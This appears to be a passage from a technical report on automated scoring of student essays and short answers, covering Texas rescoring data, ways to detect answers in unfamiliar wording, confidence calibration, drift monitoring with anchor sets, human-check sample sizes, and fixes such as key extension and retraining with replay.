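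The rules also allow scores to rise but not to fall. If two careful readers differ by a point on 40% of essays, equally often in each direction, a second reading will raise 20% of the scores and leave the rest unchanged. The result looks like harsh scoring even though neither reader is harsher.

The agency stresses that the raised scores are a small share of all the tests. When the newspaper reported, nearly 6,200 scores had changed statewide out of more than 3 million reading tests, or about 0.2%. But this is not an error rate either, because nobody had rescored the millions of tests that districts did not submit.

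The third-grade results are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. Scores rose on 85% of roughly 450 third-grade tests from Dallas, and in nearly 40% of cases the gain was at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Many of the original scores were probably wrong. Vocabulary could have been the cause, but eight- and nine-year-olds also misspell words and organise their writing in unexpected ways, and the figures do not separate these causes.

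The Texas rescoring figures include errors by human scorers as well as by the engine. Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests reached 64,489 in spring 2026 and that the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores. People had originally assigned 42% of those scores and computers 58%. Since computers score roughly three-quarters of written responses, human scores were over-represented among the corrections. This doesn't mean people are worse scorers, because the engine passes them many borderline responses, on which a second reader is more likely to disagree.

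The agency told one superintendent that the changes reflected "the inherent variability in evaluating writing", not automated scoring. A Texas court took a similar view in July 2025 when ruling against districts that had challenged the tests. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership, told The Austin Chronicle that the results were a concern but not decisive evidence against the engine. He was more worried that people would stop checking it over time. The agency responded that it compares the engine with human scorers throughout the scoring period, and that if their scores diverge, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers.

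The state may already have the data to answer the question about vocabulary. According to The Texas Tribune, the responses that go to human scorers include a random sample, which districts did not select. The agency could group that sample by the share of words missing from the training responses, then compare the engine's scores with the human scores in each group. If unfamiliar words cause low scores, the engine's scores should fall further below the human scores as that share rises.

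With the December 2025 tests, the Texas Education Agency (2026) began automatically rescoring essays when a student's total was within one point of the next performance level. The agency did not specify in its announcement who does this rescoring, but people do all the rescoring that districts request. Families of these students no longer need to request a rescore or risk paying $50. But because the rule considers only the score, an essay that lost three points for unfamiliar wording would not qualify if the student's total was two points short of the next level.

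## Detecting answers the grader is not fit to score

Texas now rescores essays whose totals fall just short of a performance level, whether or not their wording caused a scoring problem. To find answers whose wording may have caused one, an operator can examine the text of each answer, the grader's confidence in the score, or changes in the grader's scores over time. People can also rescore a sample of the answers. The automatic checks are all limited because they mostly measure how unusual an answer is, and an unusual answer may still have the right score.

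### Measuring unfamiliar text

The simplest check is the share of an answer's words that are out-of-vocabulary words, meaning that they are missing from the vocabulary *V* of the training answers:

$$\text{OOV}(a) = \frac{\text{number of words in } a \text{ that are not in } V}{\text{number of words in } a}$$

Suppose *V* contains "mutation", "changes", "gene" and "DNA". After the program drops "a" and "the", the answer "A mutant gene alters the DNA" has four words. Two of them, "mutant" and "alters", are missing from *V*, so its share is 50%. The check also works for a language model that can represent any word, because it compares the answer with the training answers, not the model's own word pieces.

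The longer the answer, the less one unknown word raises the share. One unknown word among 40 gives only 2.5%, even if the whole mark depends on that word. The check also misses familiar words used in a new sense. Early in a biology course, students may use "fitness" to mean bodily strength, and later to mean success in leaving offspring. Because the word is in *V* both times, the share stays at zero even though the evidence behind the grader's score is out of date. The check also misses new combinations of old words. If "mutant" and "gene" each occurred somewhere in the training answers, it does not flag "mutant gene".

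A second check looks at a whole batch of answers for terms that have become more common. If a term occurs in a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of *n*<sub>1</sub> training answers and a share *p*<sub>2</sub> of *n*<sub>2</sub> new ones, and *p* is its share in both sets together, then a standard test statistic is:

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

In the 2011 biology study, "differential" occurred three times in 500 answers from Ohio State and 12 times in 500 from the Michigan State non-majors. If each occurrence is counted as a separate answer, *z* is 2.3, which would be fairly strong evidence if "differential" were the only word tested. But an operator who scans 500 terms should expect up to ten differences that large by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent these false alarms, around 3.9, would miss "differential". It is probably better to use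 a loose threshold and give a teacher the list of terms that have become more frequent, since a teacher can tell in seconds which ones belong to the course. The list comes too late for the first students who use a term, and it does not show whether the grader mishandles that term.

A third check measures how far an answer lies from the training answers in embedding space. If *e*(*a*) is the embedding of the new answer and *D* is the set of training answers, the distance to the nearest one is:

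$$d(a) = 1 - \max_{t \in D}\ \cos\big(e(a), e(t)\big)$$

A detector that represents words with similar meanings as close together gives less weight to harmless synonyms, such as "alters" for "changes". It can therefore pass an answer that a word-count grader will mark wrong because the grader cannot relate the two verbs. The detector may also fail to flag the false answer "Mutation never changes DNA", because it lies close to correct answers.

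Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, which the operator can first adapt to the training answers. For an answer of *n* words:

$$\text{PPL}(a) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that each word was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely words. Unlike a vocabulary list, perplexity can detect a strange combination of ordinary words. But repetition lowers it, so an answer that repeats the same phrase five times may count as very familiar.

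*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared perplexity with a classifier's confidence as ways to spot text from a new source. The researchers adapted the language model GPT-2 and a classifier to one collection of texts, then mixed in texts from another. In the table, the first two columns of figures give the percent chance that a random new text looks more suspicious than a random familiar one, where guessing would give 50.

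| Change in the texts | Perplexity | Classifier's confidence | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews to business reviews | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| Sentence pairs from other genres | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
| News on topics absent from training | 60.2 | 78.9 | No correct label available |

Perplexity separated the business reviews almost perfectly from the movie reviews the classifier had learned from, although the classifier was slightly more accurate on the business reviews. Perplexity worked equally well on the sentence pairs, where the classifier lost 12 points. A filter based on perplexity would therefore have flagged both datasets, though only the sentence pairs needed attention. A school that sent every unusual answer to a teacher could waste much of the teacher's time on answers the grader had scored correctly.

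The classifier's confidence hardly changed on the business reviews because it depended on words linked to the label. "Beautifully" suggests a positive review of a film or a book, and the classifier can ignore the word "movie" or "book" beside it. An example-based grader may likewise treat a new technical term as irrelevant to the score. If that term earns the mark, the grader misgrades the answer with no loss of confidence.

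### What a confidence score means

A grader's confidence is the probability it assigns to its verdict being correct. Confidence calibration adjusts this number to match how often the grader is right, so that 80% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Systems that send answers to people when the grader's confidence is low, such as *CHiL(L)Grader*, depend on this calibration.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The operator sorts *n* verdicts into *B* groups by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving larger groups more weight:

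$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

In an invented set of 100 verdicts, the grader gives 60 a confidence of 0.95, but only 80% of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.70, and 65% of those are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction. With two possible verdicts, the grader turns a total *z* into a probability, as the word-count model did earlier. Temperature scaling divides the total by a number *T* first:

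$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|/T}}$$

The operator chooses the *T* that best fits a set of scored answers. Here, *T* = 2 lowers 0.95 to 0.81 and 0.70 to 0.60, and the ECE drops to about 0.03. Every verdict stays the same, because dividing *z* by a positive number never changes its sign. Scaling also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so a teacher who checks the 20 least certain answers gets the same 20 as before.

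The word-count model described earlier has a confidence of 0.88 when it rejects an answer in which it recognises no words, and 0.87 when it accepts "mutation in the DNA". Scaling with *T* = 2 lowers these figures to 0.73 and 0.72. The rejected answer still has the higher confidence, so any threshold that sends it to a teacher also sends the accepted one.

A grader can have a low ECE and still reject every correct answer in new wording, because calibration is measured as an average over a group of verdicts. Suppose 500 verdicts have a confidence of 0.88 and 440 of them are right, which is perfect calibration. The 60 mistakes could include all 20 of the correct answers in new wording. A temperature chosen on last year's answers has a further problem, since those answers may not contain the new wording at all.

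### Confidence in language-model graders

An operator can estimate a language model's confidence by asking it for a number, running it several times and counting how often the verdicts agree, or reading the probability it assigned to the word "yes" or "no". In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on seven models and three collections of science answers. Asking for a number worked best, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166. The ECE was 0.229 for agreement between five runs, which takes five times the computation, and 0.235 for the probability of the verdict.

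Most of the confidence scores were too high to be very useful. Of the stated numbers and verdict probabilities, 86% were above 0.8. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of the verdicts, yet average accuracy was between 69% and 78%, depending on the collection and the size of the models. At least a tenth of the verdicts must therefore have been unanimous and wrong. Repeating the question reveals random variation in a model's output, but not phrases that the model consistently misreads.

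If a school allowed at most 5% of automatic verdicts to be wrong, the best combination of model and method in the study could have scored 19.5% of the answers, leaving the rest to people. The study's models had up to 120 billion parameters, and the strongest current models are more capable, so the share is probably larger now. But while the larger models in the study were more accurate on all three collections, the probabilities they assigned to their verdicts were worse calibrated on two of them.

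Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, added information from other students' answers. They grouped similar answers by their embeddings and checked whether people had given the answers in each group the same score. If a share *p* of a group was correct, its uncertainty is:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This figure is 0 when all the answers in a group have the same score, 0.47 when nine out of ten do, and 1 when half are right. A new answer takes the figure of the nearest group. The researchers fed this figure into a second program, along with the answer's length and the model's confidence measured in the same three ways.

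The researchers tested the method on 4,562 science answers, using a tenth of them to set it up. The language model alone graded 70.4% of the rest correctly. When the researchers set aside the 40% with the lowest combined confidence, accuracy on the remainder rose to about 90%. At those rates, the model would misgrade about 30 answers in a batch of 100, and a teacher who read the 40 set aside would see about 24 of those errors.

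These results also show that a low average error can hide a large error in one group. Agreement between runs had the lowest ECE of any method, 0.029, but in its worst group the confidence was off by 28 percentage points. The combined method had a slightly higher ECE, 0.044, but was never off by more than 10 points in any group. Cong and colleagues ranked the simple methods differently than Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues did, perhaps because Cong's team calibrated every method before comparing them, while the other team used the raw numbers.

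The grouping step can fail on new wording because it gives each answer the uncertainty of the nearest group, however far away that group is. A correct answer in strange wording gets low uncertainty if the nearest group is uniformly wrong. The set-up answers also came at random from the same collection as the test answers, so the 90% applies to a class whose wording has not changed since the set-up. Combining *H* with the distance *d*(*a*) is an obvious thing to try.

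### Why a threshold fails on the next question

A school that relies on a grader's confidence has to set a threshold, ideally before the exam. Bexte, Horbach and colleagues (2024), in *Scoring with Confidence?*, tested whether one threshold can work for many questions. Their graders gave each answer the score of the most similar reference answer and used that similarity as the confidence. Each question had five reference answers per score, about as many as a teacher might be willing to write. The questions came from a German university statistics exam and four public collections.

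The target for each collection was an F1 score about 0.10 above that of fully automatic grading, and each question's threshold was the lowest that reached it. These thresholds varied widely even within a collection, except in a set of short questions from the US citizenship exam, graded by counting edits, where they fell between 0.92 and 0.99. On many other questions, reaching the target meant leaving more than half of the answers to people. Raising a single threshold for all questions did not help much, because F1 stayed level over a wide range and improved only once people were scoring a large share of the answers.

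The same similarity score means different things on different questions. One statistics question asks for the name of a method, "a-priori power analysis", and correct answers to it look nearly alike, so an answer with a similarity of 0.7 could easily name a different method. On a question that asks for an explanation in the student's own words, 0.7 might be as close as any correct answer gets. A threshold that is safe for the first question would send nearly all the good answers to the second to a teacher.

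An operator could set a threshold for each question by first having people score some of its answers. *Down the cascades of Omethi* (Zehner, Shin and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for partly automatic scoring in large assessments that sets the threshold this way, balancing the correct scores it accepts against the wrong ones it stops. In a large assessment, the work of scoring these answers is spread over thousands of students. Bexte and colleagues were considering exams whose questions a university uses only once, where scoring enough answers to find the threshold removes much of the labor that automatic grading saves. They also acknowledge that an earlier study of medical exam questions had good results with the same idea, and suggest that it had more reference answers and easier questions.

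### Rescoring the same essays

All these checks depend on the grader staying the same, which is a poor assumption when a school rents a language model from a company that updates it. To detect such changes, the operator can have the grader periodically rescore an anchor set, which is a fixed set of answers with known scores, and compare the results.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested how large the set needs to be. Twelve language models from four providers each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The twelve included five pairs of an older and a newer version.

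| Version change | Average shift in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams would have recorded a 133-point drop even if its students wrote as well as before. Neither the size nor the direction of the shifts was predictable, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next.

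To detect a shift, Sunkavalli took the difference between the two versions' scores on each anchor essay and applied a paired *t*-test. If the average difference over *m* essays is *d̄* and the standard deviation of the differences is *s*, then:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{m}}$$

With 20 anchor essays, the test's power, or its chance of detecting a real change, was at least 0.86 for four of the five changes. It gave a false alarm about 5% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays because the uncertainty, *s*/√*m*, is too large with 20. The standard deviations ranged from 47 to 104 points, and even with 47, the uncertainty is 10.5 points for 20 essays, more than half the shift, compared with 4.7 points for 100. The size of an anchor set should therefore depend on the smallest shift that would matter to students. The set should be larger when many totals cluster around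 a pass mark than when the scores are for a rough weekly report.

Each anchor score in this test was an average of three runs, so 20 essays meant 60 calls to each version. Sunkavalli had registered the study's main hypotheses in advance, but the monitoring test was an exploratory addition. All the models ran on one company's platform, so a change in its software could have contributed to some of the shifts.

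Monitoring agreement with human scores detected the change less efficiently. A monitor based on QWK, a measure of that agreement, would detect the 133-point drop 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% of the time with 50, but it could not show whether the new version was harsher or more lenient. Correlation would have been even less useful, because all twelve models correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

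An anchor set can miss a shift in students' vocabulary. The Texas engine does not learn as it scores, so it should give the same anchor essays the same scores in May as in December. If students start writing "differential survival" in between, the December anchor set will not contain the term, and its scores will stay steady even if the engine rejects correct answers that use it. To detect those errors, the operator also needs people to score a fresh sample of answers.

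| What has changed | Grader's scores on the anchors | Current teacher's scores on the anchors | Grader against teacher on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | Change | Stay the same | Agreement may change anywhere |
| The students' vocabulary | Stay the same | Stay the same | May diverge on answers in new wording |
| The standard of correctness | Stay the same | Change | Diverge where the standard moved |

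### How many answers people have to check

If an error affects a share *p* of all answers, a random sample of *n* answers contains at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To make that 95%, the sample has to satisfy:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If an error affects 0.5% of answers, a teacher must check 598 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Checking 50 answers gives only a 22% chance. A sample of 598 will contain about three cases on average, which is rarely enough to recognise a pattern.

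When answers are marked simply right or wrong, false negatives can occur only among the answers the grader rejected, so only those need checking. If the grader rejects 40% of answers, an error that affects 0.5% of all answers affects 1.25% of the rejected ones, and a random sample of 239 rejected answers has a 95% chance of including at least one such error. Reviewers should not know that the grader rejected these answers, because they may be swayed by the rejection.

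Scoring errors can go unnoticed even in a very large testing program. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's school tests received wrong scores in 2025. The state's education department attributed this to a temporary technical issue, so unfamiliar wording was not the cause. In July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that three scores did not fit the essays. Two were off by one and two points, and the third was 0 out of 7 for an essay that a district official would have given a 6. The testing contractor then investigated and rescored the affected essays.

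Human scorers already read 10% of the essays from grades 3 to 8 after the program has scored them, and every essay from grade 10, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. Faulty scores made up 0.19% of the total, so by the formula above, about 1,600 random essays would have had a 95% chance of including one. The district official suggested that 10% might not be enough, but 10% of all the essays is 75,000, which would have included about 140 of the affected essays if the fault had occurred at random.

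The department has not explained why these readings did not reveal the fault. The fault may have arisen after the comparison, or the readings may not have included the affected batch. Scorers may also have disagreed with the program on those essays without anyone noticing, because the disagreements did not stand out in the totals.

Figures from New Zealand show how easily that could happen. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA’s internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, compared a program with human markers on about 37,000 essays for a national writing assessment. Averaged over four tasks and four criteria, the scores were identical 79.7% of the time, and QWK was 0.717. Now suppose a fault like the one in Massachusetts spoiled 0.19% of those scores:

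$$0.797 - 0.797 \times 0.0019 \approx 0.795$$

Exact agreement would fall from 79.7% to 79.5%. QWK would fall by about 0.002 if each spoiled score were one point off, and by roughly 0.02 if each were off by three points, the most the four-point scale allows. In normal operation, the program's QWK already varied from 0.62 to 0.79 between tasks and criteria, so nobody would notice either change. The same insensitivity left kappa at 0.96 in the earlier example of 1,000 answers.

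The largest disagreements are more revealing than the average. In the New Zealand data, 99.8% of the program's scores were within one point of the human score. At that rate, 75,000 readings would produce about 150 larger disagreements, and a fault that caused 140 more would nearly double that number. The reviewers recommended that the qualifications authority investigate six such outliers. The authority has since added checks that flag problems with an essay's text so that a person can mark it.

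### Random and targeted samples

The Lowell teacher found, from three essays, a fault that tens of thousands of human readings had not revealed. Knowing the students probably helped, since a zero looks wrong to someone who has read that child's work all year. Checks of suspicious scores find far more errors per answer than random checks. The Dallas Morning News reported that Texas districts had submitted roughly 21,600 reading tests from 2025 for rescoring, and that 28% of the scores changed.

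As with the Dallas figures, that percentage does not apply to tests that nobody submitted. The number of complaints is no better a measure, because it depends on how willing people are to complain. Texas requests could have jumped in 2026 even if the engine was as accurate as before.

Even a large human-marked set may not be a random sample. Humans marked the 37,000 New Zealand essays because they were close to the pass mark. The agreement figures therefore apply to borderline essays, and agreement could be higher or lower on the rest.

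An operator can combine the two kinds of sample by using the text checks to decide where people should look. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 answers contain a term absent from the training answers, and that the grader has wrongly rejected 40 of those 500 and 10 of the other 9,500. The overall error rate is 0.5%, so a random sample of all the answers needs 598 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one wrong rejection. Among the answers with the new term, the rate is 8%, so a random sample of about 36 is enough.

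To estimate the overall rate, the operator also has to sample the unflagged answers and weight each group by its size. If *e*<sub>1</sub> is the error rate among the flagged answers and *e*<sub>2</sub> the rate among the rest, the overall rate is:

$$e = 0.05\,e_1 + 0.95\,e_2$$

With the true rates, this gives 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 0.105% = 0.5%. Leaving out the second group would save most of the work, but it would miss correct answers that the grader rejected because they used a familiar word in a new sense, as well as faults unrelated to wording, like the one in Massachusetts.

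## Bringing a grader back into line

When checks show that a grader rejects correct answers, its operator can adjust the scores, extend the answer key or dictionary, or retrain the grader on newly scored answers. The right fix depends on what has changed.

| Remedy | The grader has become harsher or more lenient | Students use new words for the same ideas | The standard of correctness has changed |
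|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the scores | Works if the change is the same for all answers | Does not work | Works only if every score should move equally |
| Extend the key or dictionary | Not relevant, since a key changes only when somebody edits it | Works for the expressions added | Works if somebody also removes or tightens old entries |
| Retrain | Works | Works if the newly scored answers contain the new words | Works if somebody first rescores the old training answers |

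### Adjusting the scores

The simplest adjustment adds the same number to every score. It suits a grader whose severity has changed for everyone. Adding 133 points, for example, would restore the average after the harshest version change Sunkavalli measured.

*CHiL(L)Grader*, which tests a system for retraining graders, reports that a version of the language model Llama 3.1, trained on answers from a university course, gave grades that were 1.87 points too high on average. The researchers rejected it for that reason, although its QWK of 0.677 was slightly above the 0.669 of the model they chose. The same remedy, subtracting 1.87 from every grade, might have made the model usable, provided that its grades were too high by about the same amount for all students.

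New wording affects only some students. Suppose that a share *p* of answers use a new term and that the grader gives each of them *δ* points too few. The average score is then too low by *pδ*, and an operator who notices might add that amount to every score. The average size of the error per answer changes as follows:

$$\text{before: } p\,\delta \qquad\qquad \text{after: } p(\delta - p\delta) + (1-p)\,p\delta = 2p(1-p)\,\delta$$

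If 5% of answers lose 2 points each, adding 0.1 points to every score corrects the average score but makes the grading worse. The students who used the new term are still 1.9 points short, and everybody else has 0.1 points too many, so the average size of the error rises from 0.10 to 0.19 points. An operator who watched only the root mean squared error would think the adjustment had helped, because that figure falls slightly, from 0.45 to 0.44.

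A more flexible adjustment gives each question its own conversion from the grader's output to a grade. Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues, in *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, have a teacher grade 15 answers per question, chosen to cover the range of similarity to the reference answer. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the similarity of a graded answer and *h*<sub>i</sub> is the teacher's grade, a new answer with similarity *s* receives a weighted average:

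$$f(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,h_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-s_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Graded answers with a similarity close to *s* count most, and *σ*, which worked best at 0.046, controls how quickly the weight falls. On a collection of computer science answers graded from 0 to 5, the root mean squared error was 0.717 points, and it fell to about 0.60 with 23 graded answers per question.

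But an adjustment that uses only the grader's output can't separate answers that the grader scored alike. With this formula, two answers to the same question always get the same grade if they have the same similarity. In the earlier example, the correct answer "A mutant gene alters the DNA" had a similarity of 0.29 and the wrong answer "Animals alter their DNA" had 0.33. Suppose a teacher gave them 5 and 0, and no other graded answer has a similarity close to theirs. The formula then gives the correct answer 3.0 and the wrong one 2.0, even though the teacher's grades for both are in the data.

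### Extending the key

A new entry in an answer key affects only the answers that contain it, so it can correct the marks of a few misjudged answers without changing the rest. Someone first has to find the missing entries. In *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, teachers on two courses for medical students read every answer that the key had marked wrong and added the correct ones to the list. One teacher did the grading and consulted a second when in doubt. This procedure can catch every false negative, but it misses false positives because nobody rereads the accepted answers.

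Texas reviews its school tests in a similar way each year. In September, Menchaca (2026) reported in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that experts had reread answers in which students had typed a number, a word or a short phrase, looking for any that deserved credit but did not fit the original scoring rules. About 27,200 students gained credit, and scores rose on 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams reviewed. The agency lowered no scores. Its automated scoring engine had not scored any of these answers, because it handles only longer ones.

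The review affected schools as well as students, because Texas bases its school ratings largely on these tests. For example, a Galveston middle school that had received a D gained six points, bringing its rating to 75, according to The Texas Tribune.

The 1.7% figure is a better guide than the Dallas figures to how often scoring rules fail, because the agency did not depend on districts to pick out suspicious tests. But the figure does not show how often unfamiliar wording was the cause. The agency's only example was a misspelling, "ferst" for "first", and it did not say how many of the students had misspelled a word and how many had used a different one.

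When a person and a key disagree, the key may not need a new entry. *Evaluation of a Computer-Based Morphological Analysis Method for Free-Text Responses* examined such disagreements one by one. In the Japanese medical exam, residents wrote a handover for a patient who had fainted after breaking a leg. Two human scorers and the program each judged whether 39 residents had mentioned each of 18 concepts. The scorers and the program disagreed on 14 of the 702 judgments. In 11 of those, only the scorers gave credit.

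When the researchers reread the answers, they sided with the program in 10 of the 14 cases. Three were correct answers that the scorers had overlooked. The other seven were among the 11 answers that the program had rejected:

| What the resident wrote | Cases | Was the program right to reject it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dimmed vision" | 1 | No | Add it to the key |
| "Improved quickly" | 1 | No | Add it to the key and the dictionary |
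| "Plunged into darkness and fell" | 2 | No | None that a word list can offer |
| "Echo" or "echography" | 3 | Yes, because the type of scan is unclear | None |
| "Injury" for a fracture | 1 | Yes, because it is too vague | None |
| "Disturbance of consciousness" for fainting | 1 | Yes, because it is medically inaccurate | None |
| A misspelled term | 2 | Yes, under the exam's rules | None |

If the developers had added every expression the scorers accepted, the key would have given credit for "echo" and "injury". The developers suggest accepting "valve motion" instead, since a resident who wants an echo to check valve motion clearly means a heart scan. But the program would then also credit an answer that mentions valve motion without requesting a scan. The same problem occurs with negation, because the program finds "heart murmur" in "no heart murmur".

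Written Japanese has no spaces between words, so the program uses a dictionary to split sentences into words. It may break up a term that the dictionary lacks, as if "ultrasound" were "ultra" and "sound". An expression like "improved quickly" therefore has to go into the dictionary, so that it stays whole, and into the key, so that it earns the mark.

The Japanese developers and the Texas agency treated misspellings differently. The medical exam tested whether doctors could pass on information reliably, so the examiners had decided in advance that a misspelled term was wrong. The Texas agency was willing to give credit for the misspelling "ferst". Either rule can be right, depending on what the test is supposed to measure, but the program cannot determine which one applies.

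The researchers describe their 39 residents as a calibration sample for an exam that about 9,000 people take each year. The sample is small for finding rare expressions. If 1% of examinees use a correct expression that the key lacks, about 90 people a year will lose the mark, but there is only a 32% chance that at least one of the 39 used it.

### Retraining with a teacher's corrections

When a grader has no answer key to extend, its operator has to retrain it. *CHiL(L)Grader* describes a cycle in which a teacher corrects the answers the grader is unsure of and the grader learns from the corrections. One set of tests used answers from a master's-level data-mining course, graded out of 5, 8 or 10.

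1. The researchers train Qwen 2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 3,770 scored answers from earlier exams.
2. For each new answer, the model computes a probability for every possible grade. The program rescales these probabilities by temperature scaling, picks the most likely grade and uses its probability as the confidence.
3. A confidence gate accepts the grade if the confidence is at least 0.4. Otherwise, a teacher grades the answer.
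4. The teacher's grades become new training examples. For each question among them, the program finds the three most similar old questions and adds scored answers to those. The technique of mixing in old examples is called replay.
5. The program trains the model on the mixture, changing only a small set of added parameters. It then fits the temperature again and moves on to the next batch of answers.

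Replay is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that trains on a few new examples loses what it learned from the old ones. If a model trains repeatedly on only three corrected answers, it can get worse at everything else without being penalized. Replay mixes old examples into the training, so the model is also penalized for mistakes on those.

Replay suits vocabulary shift because the old scores are still valid when only the words have changed. It can work against the corrections if the grading standard has changed. In the evolution course, replaying answers from before the lecture on recombination with their old scores would teach the grader that "mutation" alone still earns full marks. Somebody has to rescore those answers or leave them out.

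### How well the cycle worked

The researchers had reason to want a grader that adapts. When they trained ordinary graders on the data-mining course, QWK was on average 0.250 lower on the test answers than on the answers used to check the training. They attribute the drop to shift within a single course. But 84 of the 261 test answers were to questions missing from the training set. QWK was 0.705 on familiar questions and 0.365 on new ones, so the new questions probably caused much of the drop.

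The table shows the results of the cycle on the data-mining answers and on SciEntsBank, where every test question was new. The "before" and "after" figures cover only the answers the gate accepted.

| Answers | Share accepted | QWK before | QWK after | QWK on answers left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining, cycle 1 | 35.1% | 0.458 | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| SciEntsBank, cycle 1 | 36.1% | 0.426 | 0.764 | 0.253 |
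| SciEntsBank, cycle 2 | 43.2% | 0.390 | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| SciEntsBank, cycle 3 | 47.5% | 0.412 | 0.715 | 0.501 |

The jump from 0.458 to 0.882 is weak evidence of fast learning because it rests on very few answers. In the second batch of 131 data-mining answers, the gate accepted 35.1%, or 46 answers. In the first batch of 130, it had accepted 97.7%, which left about three answers to correct. No teacher took part, because the researchers simulated the corrections with scores already in the data.

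Three corrections, even with replayed answers, are unlikely to have taught the model much about the course. More likely, grading of the accepted answers improved because the gate became stricter, accepting 35.1% of answers instead of 97.7%. Over all answers, accepted or not, QWK on familiar questions rose only from 0.705 to 0.719, and exact agreement fell from 41.6% to 30.3%. QWK on new questions rose more, from 0.365 to 0.474, but that figure comes from 42 answers.

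In a test on EngSAF, the collection of engineering answers, raising the gate's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 by itself increased QWK on the accepted answers in the last batch from 0.672 to 0.840. The share of answers accepted fell from 90.3% to 44.6%.

The SciEntsBank results went up and down, but the researchers describe them as progressive improvement. They attribute the weak second cycle to a temporary shift in that batch but did not test this explanation. QWK on the accepted SciEntsBank answers never reached 0.80, although the researchers claim that level for all three collections in the paper's summary.

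The fitted temperatures contradict another of the paper's general claims, that language models trained to grade are overconfident. The values for SciEntsBank (1.170) and EngSAF (1.816) lower confidence, but the value for the data-mining course (0.337) is below 1 and so raises it. With two possible grades, that value would turn a confidence of 0.60 into 0.77. This grader was therefore right more often than its uncorrected confidence implied. The paper cites an expected calibration error of about 0.27 on this course as evidence of overconfidence, but that measure ignores whether confidence is too high or too low. Raising confidence also lets more answers through the gate, which may be why so few reached the simulated teacher.

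The evidence for replay is inconclusive. In a run without it, QWK fell from 0.863 to 0.025, hardly better than chance. But that run used Llama 3.1, not Qwen 2.5, and a smaller Llama model fell to −0.071 even with replay. A fair test would run the same model with and without replay. Forgetting is a well-known problem and replay takes few resources, so an operator should probably use it anyway.

### Textbooks and lecture notes

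Scored answers take a lot of work to produce, but a course already has plenty of unscored text that contains its vocabulary. Before large prompted models became common, Sung, Dhamecha and colleagues tried using textbooks to train a grader in *Pre-Training BERT on Domain Resources for Short Answer Grading* (2019). They started with BERT, a language model trained on about 3.3 billion words of general English, and trained it further on 1.1 million words from six textbooks to teach it which words and sentences belong together. They then trained it on scored answers as usual.

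The textbooks covered only two of the four subjects in the researchers' data. In another test, they replaced the textbooks with questions from all four subjects, paired with reference answers and correct student answers. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, with each label counting equally.

| Subject | Covered by the textbooks | BERT | BERT with textbooks | BERT with question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
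| Physiology | Yes | 81.35 | 82.28 | 83.36 |
| American government | Yes | 74.55 | 76.25 | 76.25 |
| Psychology (human development) | No | 78.69 | 78.05 | 78.73 |
| Psychology (abnormal) | No | 80.06 | 79.10 | 81.41 |

Scores rose by one or two points in the subjects the textbooks covered and fell by up to one point in psychology. Sung and colleagues suspect the model became more specialised. The differences are small, and the paper gives only one result for each setting, so chance could account for some of them. Still, a college that updates one grader with biology textbooks should check that it hasn't become worse at history.

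A textbook can help a model learn new words for old ideas. If it uses "differential survival" in a passage about some animals living and others dying, the model may connect the two. But the model can't learn from a textbook that the lecturer now expects more than "mutation", because a textbook contains no marked answers. Today's language models were trained on far more text than BERT, probably including many textbooks, so seeing standard terms in another textbook is likely to help them less. Terms a lecturer invented would still be new to them.

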